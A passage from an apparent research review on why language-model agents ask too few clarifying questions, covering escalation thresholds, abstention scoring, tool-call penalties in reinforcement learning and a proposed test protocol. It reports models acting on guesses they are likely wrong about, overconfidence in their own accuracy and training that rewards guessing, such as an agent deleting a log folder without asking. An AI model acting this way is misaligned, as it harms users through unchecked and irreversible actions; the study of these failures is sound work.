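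Two simpler tests follow from the same formula. One is to double the stakes and the price together. At stakes of 10, an agent with a correct belief and a cost of 0.5 refuses to pay 1.6, because the reply is worth 2 and asking costs 2.1 in all. At stakes of 20, it agrees to pay 3.2, because the reply is worth 4 and asking costs 3.7. The agent that expects half the value refuses both times, because the value it expects doubles along with the price and so remains below it.

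The other test is to make the question free. The agent with the implicit cost of 0.5 still won't ask unless the stakes are above 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The agent that expects half the value will ask at any stakes, since half of a positive value is still positive.

Real agents don't switch cleanly at one price, so the experimenter has to estimate the switching point from how often they ask. Using the noise parameter T from the beads studies, the probability of asking is

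1 / (1 + exp(−(v × s − P − k) / T)).

A logistic regression of the decision to ask on stakes and price gives a constant b₀ = −k/T, a stakes coefficient b₁ = v/T and a price coefficient b₂ = −1/T. Dividing by b₂ cancels the noise parameter T, so v = −b₁/b₂ and k = b₀/b₂. If b₂ isn't clearly negative, the agent doesn't treat the price as a cost, and these ratios don't estimate v or k.

An experiment with only one price and one level of stakes shows how much this design adds. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, had language models build block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a color or a number. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. When a speaker called Pia left out a detail, it always matched the previous structure, so asking her wasted points. The missing detail matched in only 4 of the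 12 incomplete instructions from another speaker, Lisa. Asking Lisa was therefore worth 20 × 8/12 = 13.3 points on average, far more than the 5 it cost.

GPT-5.1 asked Lisa no questions. It may have had an implicit cost of at least 8.3 points, or thought its guesses were at least 75% likely to be right. In a separate experiment without questions, GPT-5.1 lowered its confidence for Lisa more than the other two models, which suggests it had noticed the problem. But confidence on a four-point scale isn't a probability. Varying the prices and payoffs would have tested the two explanations directly.

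Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Lisa 12 questions on average and Pia 11.75, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked them 9.5 and 8.5. It made sense to ask Pia a few questions before learning that she was reliable, but these models asked her almost as many as they asked Lisa. In a pilot where questions were free, models had asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so any implicit cost was smaller than the value they saw in asking. That value could still be many points.

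### When the line misleads

The implicit cost may grow with the stakes. For example, an agent might be more reluctant to interrupt a user during an important job. If its implicit cost is 0.1 × s, where s is the stakes, and it correctly values the reply at 0.2 × s, it will pay up to 0.1 × s, which is 1 at stakes of 10 and 2 at stakes of 20. An agent with no implicit cost that expects half the true value would pay up to the same amounts.

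Changing the value of the reply can separate these two agents. If the reply becomes worth 0.4 per unit of stakes, then at stakes of 10 the agent with the growing cost will pay up to (0.4 − 0.1) × 10 = 3, while the agent that halves every value will pay only up to 2. But an agent that always overestimates its own chance of being right by 10 percentage points will also pay up to 3, so the experimenter has to control what the agent believes to rule out that explanation.

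An agent may also value large rewards at less than their face value. Suppose it treats stakes of 10, 20 and 40 as if they were 10, 15 and 20. With a correct belief and no implicit cost, it accepts prices up to 2, 3 and 4. The first two prices give a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of +1, so the agent seems to undervalue the reply and to enjoy asking. We can see the mistake from the third price, which is 4 when that line predicts 5. Dean and Neligh avoided this problem in experiments with people by paying them in chances of winning a prize. Nobody knows whether language models value such chances in proportion to their probability, so an experiment on these models should use at least three levels of stakes.

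The agent may also ignore the points altogether. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave factual questions to 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The scoring rule gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 percentage points without it.

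The −0.8 figure alone would be weak evidence, because the models already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5 and had little room to go higher. But four other models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same line, raised their rate by at most 3.4 points. An experimenter should choose prices at which the agent asks about half the time, so that its rate of asking can rise or fall.

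Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right and had them choose whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring t and 1 means following the rule exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising t increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. An agent that can apply a threshold to a number in the prompt may still not apply it to its own uncertainty.

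### Holding the agent's belief fixed

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) separated costs from beliefs by telling models how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They tested eight models from four families on records of real human decisions. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

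In the first turn of each trial, the model saw the case together with a *signal*, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, and made a prediction. In the second turn, it chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate the decision to a human. The options in the second turn couldn't affect the prediction because the model had already made it.

If escalating costs the human c_l in time and a wrong action costs c_w, a model that is right with probability p should escalate when

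p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

This is the same stopping threshold as for asking a user who always knows the answer. The basic prompt mentioned no costs, so each model had to supply its own trade-off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different accuracies and took the accuracy at which the rate was 50% as the model's *implicit threshold*. Subtracting this threshold from 1 gives the cost of an escalation as a share of the cost of an error.

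| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of escalating, if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 0.19 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | below zero |

A low threshold means a model acts even when it is likely to be wrong. The paper's introduction states this backwards, but its results section states it correctly. A threshold of about 54%, typical of GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, means the model treats an escalation as 0.46 times as bad as an error, so it accepts nearly one error for every two escalations it avoids. At 91%, an escalation is only 0.09 times as bad as an error. A threshold over 100% means the line stays above 50% at every possible accuracy, as if escalating were itself a benefit. Neither a model's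 size nor its family predicted its threshold.

These figures are the best published estimates of how language models trade escalation against error, but they depend on two assumptions. The first is that the line reflects a real response to accuracy. A model that escalates in 52% of cases at 60% accuracy and 48% at 90% would get a threshold of 75%, although it hardly responds to accuracy. Every model escalated less overall as accuracy rose, but several escalated more over parts of the range.

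The other assumption is that the model's estimate of its own accuracy matches the signal. When Moon told models how likely an answer was to be right, OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated figure, but Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own estimates about as much weight as the stated figure. If a model in the escalation experiment estimated its accuracy to be higher than the signal suggested, it would act without escalating at lower stated accuracies, and its implicit cost of escalation would appear high.

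DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of loan decisions both without a signal and with a signal of 85%, its *self-estimated accuracy* is 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%).

The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate (80%) was close to its average accuracy (78%), but its self-estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method assumes that removing the signal changes only what the model believes. If the extra sentence also makes a model more willing to act, the self-estimate will be wrong.

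Thresholds and self-estimates were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model and also one of the readiest to escalate, while GPT-5-mini acted readily even though it underestimated itself in most cases. An engineer who knew only how often each model escalated couldn't have told whether a model needed better calibration or a different trade-off.

The same experiment tested whether models respond to a stated cost. In some runs, the prompt said that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so acting was the better choice only when the answer was more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often two models made the better choice.

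| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, stated cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both the cost and extended reasoning to improve much. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but made it escalate less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. GPT-5-mini made some use of the cost even at its lowest reasoning setting. As in Ding and colleagues' box game, a model may make no real comparison when it answers quickly but a fairly good one when it can reason first.

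These prompts used only one cost ratio, four. A warning that errors are costly might make a model more cautious even if it ignores the number. Ratios of 2, 4 and 10 should produce thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, whereas a model reacting only to the warning would not show this pattern. A fixed implicit cost in points also can't be inferred from the ratio alone, because doubling both the stakes and the price leaves the ratio the same.

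DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used six ratios, from 2 to 50, when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of the calculation. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of test cases in every setting, including film recommendations, which it had not been trained on. When they removed the signal, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in the same calculation. Its decisions were then correct about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time at a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters most. The model compared costs correctly, and its remaining mistakes came from its beliefs about accuracy.

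### Whether uncertainty matters more when errors are costly

An agent that weighs costs and benefits multiplies its chance of being wrong by the loss a mistake would cause. An agent might instead follow two separate rules, such as asking a bit more when it is unsure and a bit more when the job is important. Uncertainty matters more as the stakes rise only in the first case. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this interaction in people.

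In their first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had four or eight drinks, and the customer either almost certainly wanted one kind or was equally likely to want either of two kinds. With eight drinks, people asked more often when they didn't know which kind the customer wanted (an effect of 1.58 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 2.48). With four, uncertainty made no clear difference (−0.21, from −0.99 to 0.58).

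The researchers explain this with *expected regret*, also called the value of perfect information, which is the average amount a person loses by choosing now instead of with full information. Let e be the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink and d the added penalty for listing everything. A short answer has an expected loss of e and a full list has a loss of d, so the expected regret of the better option is the smaller of the two.

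In the fitted model, d was 0.32 with eight drinks and 0.11 with four, while e was 0.49 when people were unsure and 0.17 otherwise. Uncertainty therefore raised the expected regret from 0.17 to 0.32 with eight drinks. With four drinks, the expected regret was 0.11 either way, because people could always list everything at low cost. The model fitted people's choices significantly better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the cost of a full list.

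The cost in this experiment was the effort of giving a long answer. The second experiment instead varied the harm a mistake would cause. Its 118 participants read requests such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets, where opening the wrong one does no damage, or breaking down a door with a sledgehammer, where a mistake is serious. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask for clarification.

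More harmful errors raised the ratings by 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 8.5. Introducing some uncertainty raised them by 21.2 points when errors were more harmful and by 18.6 when they were less harmful. That difference is in the predicted direction, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Increasing uncertainty further, for example from two possible cabinets to three, had no measurable effect on asking, although it should have raised the value of a reply from 1/2 to 2/3 of the stakes.

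People therefore seem to ask more when acting without full information would have worse consequences, but the evidence that they multiply uncertainty by the harm of an error is weak. An imperfect line alone doesn't show that an agent departs from human behavior. The fitted model also contains a constant, 0.18, that Tsvilodub and colleagues say could be a cost of asking, but confirming that would require varying the cost, which the experiments never did.

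### What each explanation predicts

The manipulations so far give different results depending on why an agent stops early. In the table, the agent with an implicit cost has correct beliefs and a fixed cost, and the agent that expects too little has no implicit cost.

| Change to the task | Implicit information cost | Expects too little from the reply | No stable trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes | Highest accepted price rises as fast as it should | Highest accepted price rises too slowly | No steady rise |
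| Raise the price | Asks less | Asks less | Little change, or asks more |
| Double the stakes and the price together | Asks more | No change | No steady pattern |
| State that the reply is more reliable | Asks more | Asks more, if it believes the statement | Little change |
| Make the information free | Declines it at low stakes | Takes it if it sees any value in it | Depends on wording or habit |
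| Offer a dominated option (a question that loses points whatever the reply) | Never asks | Never asks | May still ask |
| Reword the task without changing payoffs | No change | No change, unless the wording changes its beliefs | May change a lot |

Offering a dominated option is the quickest way to test whether an agent takes account of the points, and all seven models in You and colleagues' main experiment failed this test. Passing it doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right. The stakes and price tests can show that, but they are only worth running on an agent that passes both the dominated-option and rewording tests.

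You and colleagues also used a subtler rewording. They raised the expert's accuracy and the price by the same amount, which leaves the expected score from asking unchanged. When help was initially free, this change led Qwen3-4B to ask 7.6 percentage points more often. In another variant, they charged the models for answering instead of for asking, which should have made asking more attractive. For six of the seven models, moving the charge had a smaller effect than it should have. This variant separates a reaction to the price from a reaction to extra words about the expert.

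An experimenter can also test each explanation by trying a remedy specific to it. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) studied why three models kept remeasuring the same candidates when they could have tried new ones. The models might have lost track of their results, not known where to look next, or run out of promising candidates. The study designed one aid for each possibility, such as a running summary of every measurement, and compared runs with and without each aid from the same random seeds. If an explanation was right, its aid should reduce the repeated measurements.

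For the log-folder agent, the matching aids would be a payment for asking, an accurate probability that its folder is the right one, and a worked comparison of the two expected payoffs. The payment should help most if the agent has an implicit cost, and the probability should help most if the agent is overconfident. Either aid might also prompt the agent to compare the payoffs when it otherwise wouldn't, so the experiment needs control runs that add text of the same length unrelated to the decision.

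Aids can also change the value of the information they are supposed to clarify. When You and colleagues gave three models a table of confidence and expected scores, the models' answers became less accurate, by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in one set-up. A less accurate agent has more to gain from asking, so the table had made asking more valuable. The escalation experiment avoids this problem by having the agent commit to an answer before it sees the table.

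### A test protocol

None of these experiments varied the stakes and the price of asking independently, so an engineer who wants to fit the line has to collect new data. A reasonable plan for the log-folder agent starts with 100 different tasks whose instructions each leave two possibilities open. The engineer runs each task with and without the missing detail to measure what that detail is worth, then gives the agent the option of asking a question at stakes of 5, 10, 20 and 40. At each level, the engineer tests five prices from zero to somewhat above the reply's true value, and a sixth price higher than the stakes. This makes 4 × 6 × 100 = 2,400 runs, or 4,800 with a second wording of the prompt.

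Whether 100 runs per condition are enough depends on how noisy the agent is. At an asking rate of 50%, the standard error from 100 independent runs is 5 percentage points. If the rate falls by 10 points for every 0.1 added to the price, the highest accepted price has a standard error of about 0.05. An implicit cost calculated from stakes of 10 and 20 then has a standard error of about 0.11, so the engineer could easily distinguish a cost of 0.5 from zero. An agent ten times as noisy would need a hundred times as many runs. The cost estimate is most precise at low stakes, because a fixed cost is then a larger part of the decision.

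The 100 runs should use different tasks, since repeating one task shows how random the agent is but not whether the result applies to other tasks. You et al. resample whole questions, keeping each question's decisions under every condition together, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. Repeated runs are still needed when the model's sampling temperature is set to zero, which is meant to make its output predictable. Park et al. used that setting and found that the same agent could still take substantially different paths.

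The engineer should fit the line at stakes of 5, 10 and 20 and write down its predictions for 40 before looking at those runs. The engineer can also check the line against the second wording and a new kind of task. Its predictions should also beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that the agent asks as often at stakes of 40 as it did at 20 when the price is the same share of the stakes. That alternative is exactly right for an agent without an implicit cost, so the line should predict better only if the agent has one.

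The engineer can then apply Caplin and Dean's conditions to the same data. NIAS requires the agent to delete the folder that the user names. The theorem assumes that information costs the same in every problem, so NIAC applies to one price at a time. At each price, it requires that the agent's accuracy not fall as the stakes rise. A real agent will sometimes violate both conditions slightly, so the engineer needs to decide beforehand how large a violation must be to count.

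A natural measure of the agent's loss is how much more it could have earned with better final actions or with its information reshuffled, as a share of its total payoff. Suppose the engineer sets the tolerance at 1%. The agent passes if the whole 95% interval for this loss is below 1% and fails if the whole interval is above 1%. Otherwise the result is undecided. Moon also fixed in advance how large an effect had to be to matter, as did You and colleagues, who counted changes within 5 percentage points as little change.

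For example, the agent that was 80% accurate at a reward of 1 and 75% accurate at a reward of 10 could have gained 0.45 by swapping, or 5.4% of its payoff of 8.3. With 100 runs at each reward, the 95% interval for that gain is about −0.6 to 1.5, so the test is inconclusive. With 1,600 runs at each reward, the interval is about 0.2 to 0.7, or 2% to 9% of the payoff, so the agent fails. If its accuracies had been 80% and 79.5%, the gain from swapping would have been about 0.5% of its payoff, and the agent would pass with enough runs.

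With several levels of stakes, the engineer searches many possible reshufflings for the most profitable one, and chance alone will usually make at least one look profitable. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's bounds on wrong verdicts address this problem for their own test. A simpler check is to run the whole analysis on simulated agents first, with the same number of runs and the same noise. If the analysis often fails agents that weigh costs correctly, or passes agents that ask at random, the engineer needs more runs or a different tolerance before testing a real agent.

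## Whether training puts a cost on asking

If an engineer runs this protocol and finds an implicit cost, training is the obvious place to look for its source. Developers finish most language models with reinforcement learning, which could plausibly produce each of the explanations for early stops. A penalty for every turn, word or tool call would teach an agent that asking is costly. If it practiced with simulated users who never answered usefully, it would learn that asking is useless. An agent could also fall into a habit of answering if it never tried a question during training, or if the people who rated its responses never saw what a question led to.

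### Penalties on turns, words and tool calls

Suppose the agent reads files for clues, each pointing to the right log folder with probability 0.7, and that in training a right deletion earns 1 and each file costs 0.07. Stopping at a lead of one clue earns 0.70 − 0.07 = 0.63 on average. Waiting for a lead of two takes 3.45 files on average and earns 0.845 − 3.45 × 0.07 = 0.60, so the agent learns to stop at a lead of one. If reading a file costs only 0.01 when the agent is in use, that policy earns 0.69, while waiting for a lead of four would earn 0.87.

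| Penalty per file in training | Lead at which the agent learns to stop | Accuracy | Average number of files | Payoff if a file really costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.967 | 9.35 | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 0.927 | 6.41 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.845 | 3.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.69 |

A penalty of twice the real cost does little harm, so a developer doesn't need to know the cost precisely. But a penalty of seven times the real cost loses about a fifth of the payoff.

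Developers can also discount the reward, which means multiplying it by a factor below 1 for each step the agent takes. With a factor of 0.9 per file, the agent again does best to stop at a lead of one. If a correct deletion is worth 10, a fixed penalty of 0.07 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.007 at stakes of 1, so an agent that has learned the fixed penalty will wait for a lead of four. The discount reduces the reward by a tenth per file whatever the stakes, so an agent that has learned it still stops at a lead of one. In the test with stakes and prices, this agent's inferred cost would grow with the stakes, and it would look like an agent that undervalues information.

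Published training recipes differ in how they penalize searching. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) describes the reward for MMSearch-R1, an agent that answers questions about images. If the agent makes any tool call, its reward for the answer shrinks by 10%. The first search therefore lowers the reward, and later searches don't lower it further. In *Harness-1* (2026), a search agent starts to lose reward only after 20 turns, and the penalty never exceeds 0.02. The same recipe gives a bonus for using a variety of tools. An agent trained that way has no reason to skip its first few searches.

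### Experiments that vary the penalty

The best causal evidence comes from Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TAR*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions about images using web search and reverse-image search, with at most two search rounds per question. The runs in the table started from the same model and used the same training questions and number of steps.

| Penalty per tool call | Questions on which the agent searched | Accuracy |
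|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.1% | 48.7% |
| None | 98.7% | 53.3% |
| 0.01 | 46.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.10 | 43.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.15 | 40.1% | 48.7% |

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't make agents stop early. When the agent was rewarded only for right answers, it went from searching on two-thirds of the questions to nearly all of them. The penalty reversed this, but its size hardly mattered. The first 0.01 cut the search rate by 52 percentage points, and raising the penalty by another 0.14 cut it by only 7 more.

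The smallest penalty, 0.01 per call, also had a larger effect than it should have. The agent trained without a penalty made 1.64 calls per question. The agent trained with this one searched on 47% of questions, so it made at least 0.47 calls per question, or at most 1.17 fewer. This reduced its penalties by at most 0.012 per question and its accuracy by 0.039. The trade would make sense only if the penalty were at least 0.033 per call, more than three times its actual value. The test questions were not the training questions, so the agent may have been closer to the best policy in training. But an engineer could not have inferred the agent's implicit cost from the penalty.

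Xu and colleagues blame a feature of the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a question succeed and four include a search. With a penalty of 0.01 for searching, the rewards are 1 and 0.99, and with a penalty of 0.15, they are 1 and 0.85. Either way, the resulting scores are +1 and −1, so a tiny penalty discourages searching as strongly as a large one.

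When only the searching attempts get a question right, the same division gives +1 for searching and −1 for answering directly. An easy question therefore discourages searching as strongly as a difficult one encourages it. If this account is right, an agent's implicit cost may depend more on how many easy questions its training included than on the penalty its developers chose. The algebra is sound, but confirming that the division caused the drop would require a comparison with training without it.

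The penalized agents still searched often on some kinds of tasks. With a penalty of 0.15, the agent searched on only 5% to 9% of tasks in which the prompt already contained web text, but on 72% to 75% of open-ended ones. The penalty's harm was clearest on DynVQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, where the search rate fell from almost 100% to 53% and accuracy fell from 43.9% to 36.7%. *ProMMSearchAgent* reports a similar pattern with the 10% reduction and calls the result a "tool-shy" policy.

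Several groups have therefore tried to penalize only unnecessary searches. *SAAS* (2026) proposes penalizing searches made when the model already knows the answer, and searches beyond the length of the shortest successful run. Xu and colleagues penalize a search only if the agent's answer was right and would have been almost as probable without the record of the search. Their agent searched on 79% of questions and was about as accurate as the one trained without a penalty. But their measure of a search's importance is crude. When they deleted the records of searches it rated unimportant and had the model answer again, the chance of a right answer fell by 55 to 60 percentage points on average.

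*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant, Gemma 2 9B, with different penalties for asking the user a question. The assistant received ambiguous questions and could answer, list several answers or ask for clarification once. Its reward was the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 100, minus a penalty per word and a penalty of 0, 2 or 20 per clarifying question. After training, it asked in 54.8%, 42.7% and 18.3% of conversations at these three penalties. At penalties not used in training, its rate of asking changed smoothly and stayed between the rates at the neighboring penalties. Without this training, Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both asked more as the penalty rose.

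The trained model was less reliable on individual questions. When raising the cost from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best choice, the model switched correctly in 45% of cases on one set of questions and 62% on another. It still learned more than Ding and colleagues' file-loading model, which settled into a fixed routine even though its reward included the cost of every step.

However, the assistant could read the cost in its prompt. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to respond to a stated cost, but not whether a model trained with a penalty that the prompt never mentions would still act as if asking had a cost after training.

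### Simulated users who don't help

Developers rarely have enough real users for reinforcement learning, so they use another language model to play the user. If that model answers badly, an agent can learn to expect little from asking. Suppose the simulated user identifies the right log folder one time in ten and otherwise gives an irrelevant reply. A question is worth 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to an agent that is 80% sure of its folder. If asking costs 0.05, the agent learns not to ask, which is the right policy for that user. The same question is worth 0.2 with a real user who always knows the answer.

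The quality of the agent's own questions has the same effect. Deng and colleagues trained their model with a strict simulated user, who revealed information only in reply to a specific and relevant question, because they worried that a more generous one would reward vague questions. But a model that can't yet phrase a specific question gets nothing from a strict user, and may stop asking before it learns how. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes such failures. Some models wrote a question and then answered it themselves, and others restated the user's request without asking anything.

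This origin has the weakest evidence. To test it, someone would have to train the same agent with users who differ only in how often they help. Berant and colleagues replaced their simulated user with another model and found similar results, but both simulated users were cooperative.

### A habit of answering

Many developers train models on human ratings of pairs of responses. A rater who sees only one turn has to compare an answer with a clarifying question, without seeing any answer that might follow. The answer will look better if it fits the rater's own reading of the request.

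*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposed a remedy that simulates the user's reply to each question and scores the question by the answer that follows. If two people read an ambiguous request differently, a direct answer satisfies only one of them and scores 0.5. A good question leads each person to the answer they wanted and scores 1, so the model learns to prefer the question. The paper shows how rating single turns can undervalue questions. It's weaker evidence that today's agents acquired their habits this way, because developers also use many other kinds of training.

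Lucky guesses can have a similar effect in methods that train a model on its best-scoring attempts. In the log-folder task, a right guess scores 1, while an attempt that includes a question scores 0.95 if the penalty for asking is 0.05. The model is therefore trained on the guess in the 80% of tasks where it is right, although asking scores better on average. Berant and colleagues noticed this problem and instead chose the sequence of actions with the best average score over all interpretations of a request.

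An agent may also never learn what a question is worth because it never asks one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions, but the resulting model never asked anything in a test on financial tables. They then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, sampling five attempts per request. If a model asks a question in 1% of attempts, only about 5% of these groups of five contain one. In the other groups, training only compares direct answers with each other.

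To encourage asking, they added two rewards. The first is for informative questions. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply, and the agent receives 0.3 times the difference in log probability. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 0.3 × ln 4 = 0.42. The second depends on whether the data set labels the request as ambiguous. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering it directly or for asking about a clear one.

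| Rewards besides the one for a right answer | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Informative questions only | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Li and colleagues explain that they added the ambiguity bonus because the reward for informative questions gives no signal in an attempt without a question. But the bonus also gives no signal if none of the five attempts at an ambiguous request includes a question, because all five lose 0.3 and subtracting the group's average cancels the loss. Once one attempt does include a question, the bonus gives it a gain of 0.6 relative to the others, whether or not the reply was useful.

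These comparisons are causal, and although each result comes from one training run, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 80 percentage points. They show that an agent may rarely ask questions even when well-formed ones carry no penalty (badly formed ones lost 0.3). The contrast with Xu and colleagues' agent also fits this account, but it is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models and tasks. That agent already searched on 64% of questions before reinforcement learning, so training had plenty of searches to reward, and rewarding right answers was enough to make it search almost always.

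The usual reward for right answers also encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of success earns more on average than admitting that something is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested the Tülu model at successive stages of training and found that it declined to answer unanswerable questions less often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This comparison shows the effect of the whole stage on one model and does not isolate the reward as the cause. It also measures declining to answer, not asking. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also found that this kind of training can encourage guessing. They reversed the effect in a small model by rewarding it for identifying what was missing.

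*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models guessed less often when they earned more for stopping their reasoning as soon as they noticed that information was missing. This reward gave stable improvements across four model families, while an ordinary length penalty and a reward for accuracy alone did not. Whether rewarding brevity makes guessing worse therefore depends on which words the reward leads a model to cut.

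### What retraining can undo

Training can reduce reluctance to ask, whatever its origin. Like Li and colleagues' model, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask when it should. It asked questions on 85.6% of instructions with missing details, and it judged correctly whether a question was needed in 84% of all cases. Asking well can also save computation. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compared an assistant before and after training in a study with human participants. The trained version achieved better results and used about half as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per round, 2,698 instead of 5,563.

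A model that asks more often hasn't necessarily learned to weigh costs. You et al. tested for this learning more directly by fine-tuning three of their small models on decisions about consulting an expert. They measured *regret*, the average number of points a model loses by not taking the action with the higher expected score. Across three training methods, regret fell by 59% to 87% on new questions.

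The models also became less consistent. Consulting an expert who is 80% accurate for 0.10 points has the same expected score as consulting one who is 95% accurate for 0.25, so a model should make the same decision in both cases. The measure of inconsistency used by You and colleagues rose from 0.05–0.10 to 0.11–0.31. Part of the rise may be a side effect of the models learning to respond to the terms of the offer, since a model that ignores them is perfectly consistent. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained with a fixed waiting cost, had an inconsistency below 0.01 because it ignored the terms.

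That version cut regret by 51%, compared with 80% for the main method, although it had no chance to learn how a changing cost should affect its choice. Much of a drop in regret can therefore come from a general shift in how often a model asks. When You and colleagues charged for answering instead of for consulting, this version's regret was 0.152 points higher than before training, because it had replaced one habit with another that suited the training conditions.

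DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had more success by teaching the model the calculation. They trained it on worked examples that take the model's accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error relative to an escalation, and compare the result with 1. At an accuracy of 70% and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate. The trained model chose almost perfectly, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training. Its one mistake was in a case where the result was exactly 1.

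This is the strongest evidence that retraining can replace a model's own trade-off with one stated in the prompt. But the method needs a prompt that states the costs and the accuracy, and most users don't give either.

### When a cost on asking is unwanted

A training penalty on questions is harmless if it matches the burden a question puts on the user. There are good reasons for some penalty. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that coding agents' performance often levels off or declines as they ask more questions before starting work. Extra questions take up the user's time and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant details. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests coding agents on ambiguous instructions, recommends that training penalize excessive turns so that agents learn to anticipate several gaps at once instead of asking about them one by one.

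Training can reduce the number of questions while improving results. Deng and colleagues attached a small model to a customer service agent to ask questions on its behalf. Before training, the model intervened 4.2 times per task, and the agent completed 14.9% of tasks, slightly fewer than it did without help. After training on a reward for informative questions, the model intervened 1.3 times per task, and the agent completed 17.8%.

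The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies per turn or per word. A per-turn penalty encourages an agent to put several questions into one message, which many users would prefer. A per-word penalty discourages long explanations, including lists of possible readings that would have made a question unnecessary. Berant and colleagues point out that the right balance depends on the setting. A driver using a voice assistant, for example, can't easily take in a long list and may prefer a short question.

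Developers' published policies don't treat asking as something to minimize. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, warns of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It says models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask when appropriate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants.

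OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgment where instructions run out, while remaining faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part on how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand the user. Such context can make a question unnecessary. For example, the log-folder agent may not need to interrupt the user if it can see that they archived one of the folders yesterday. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

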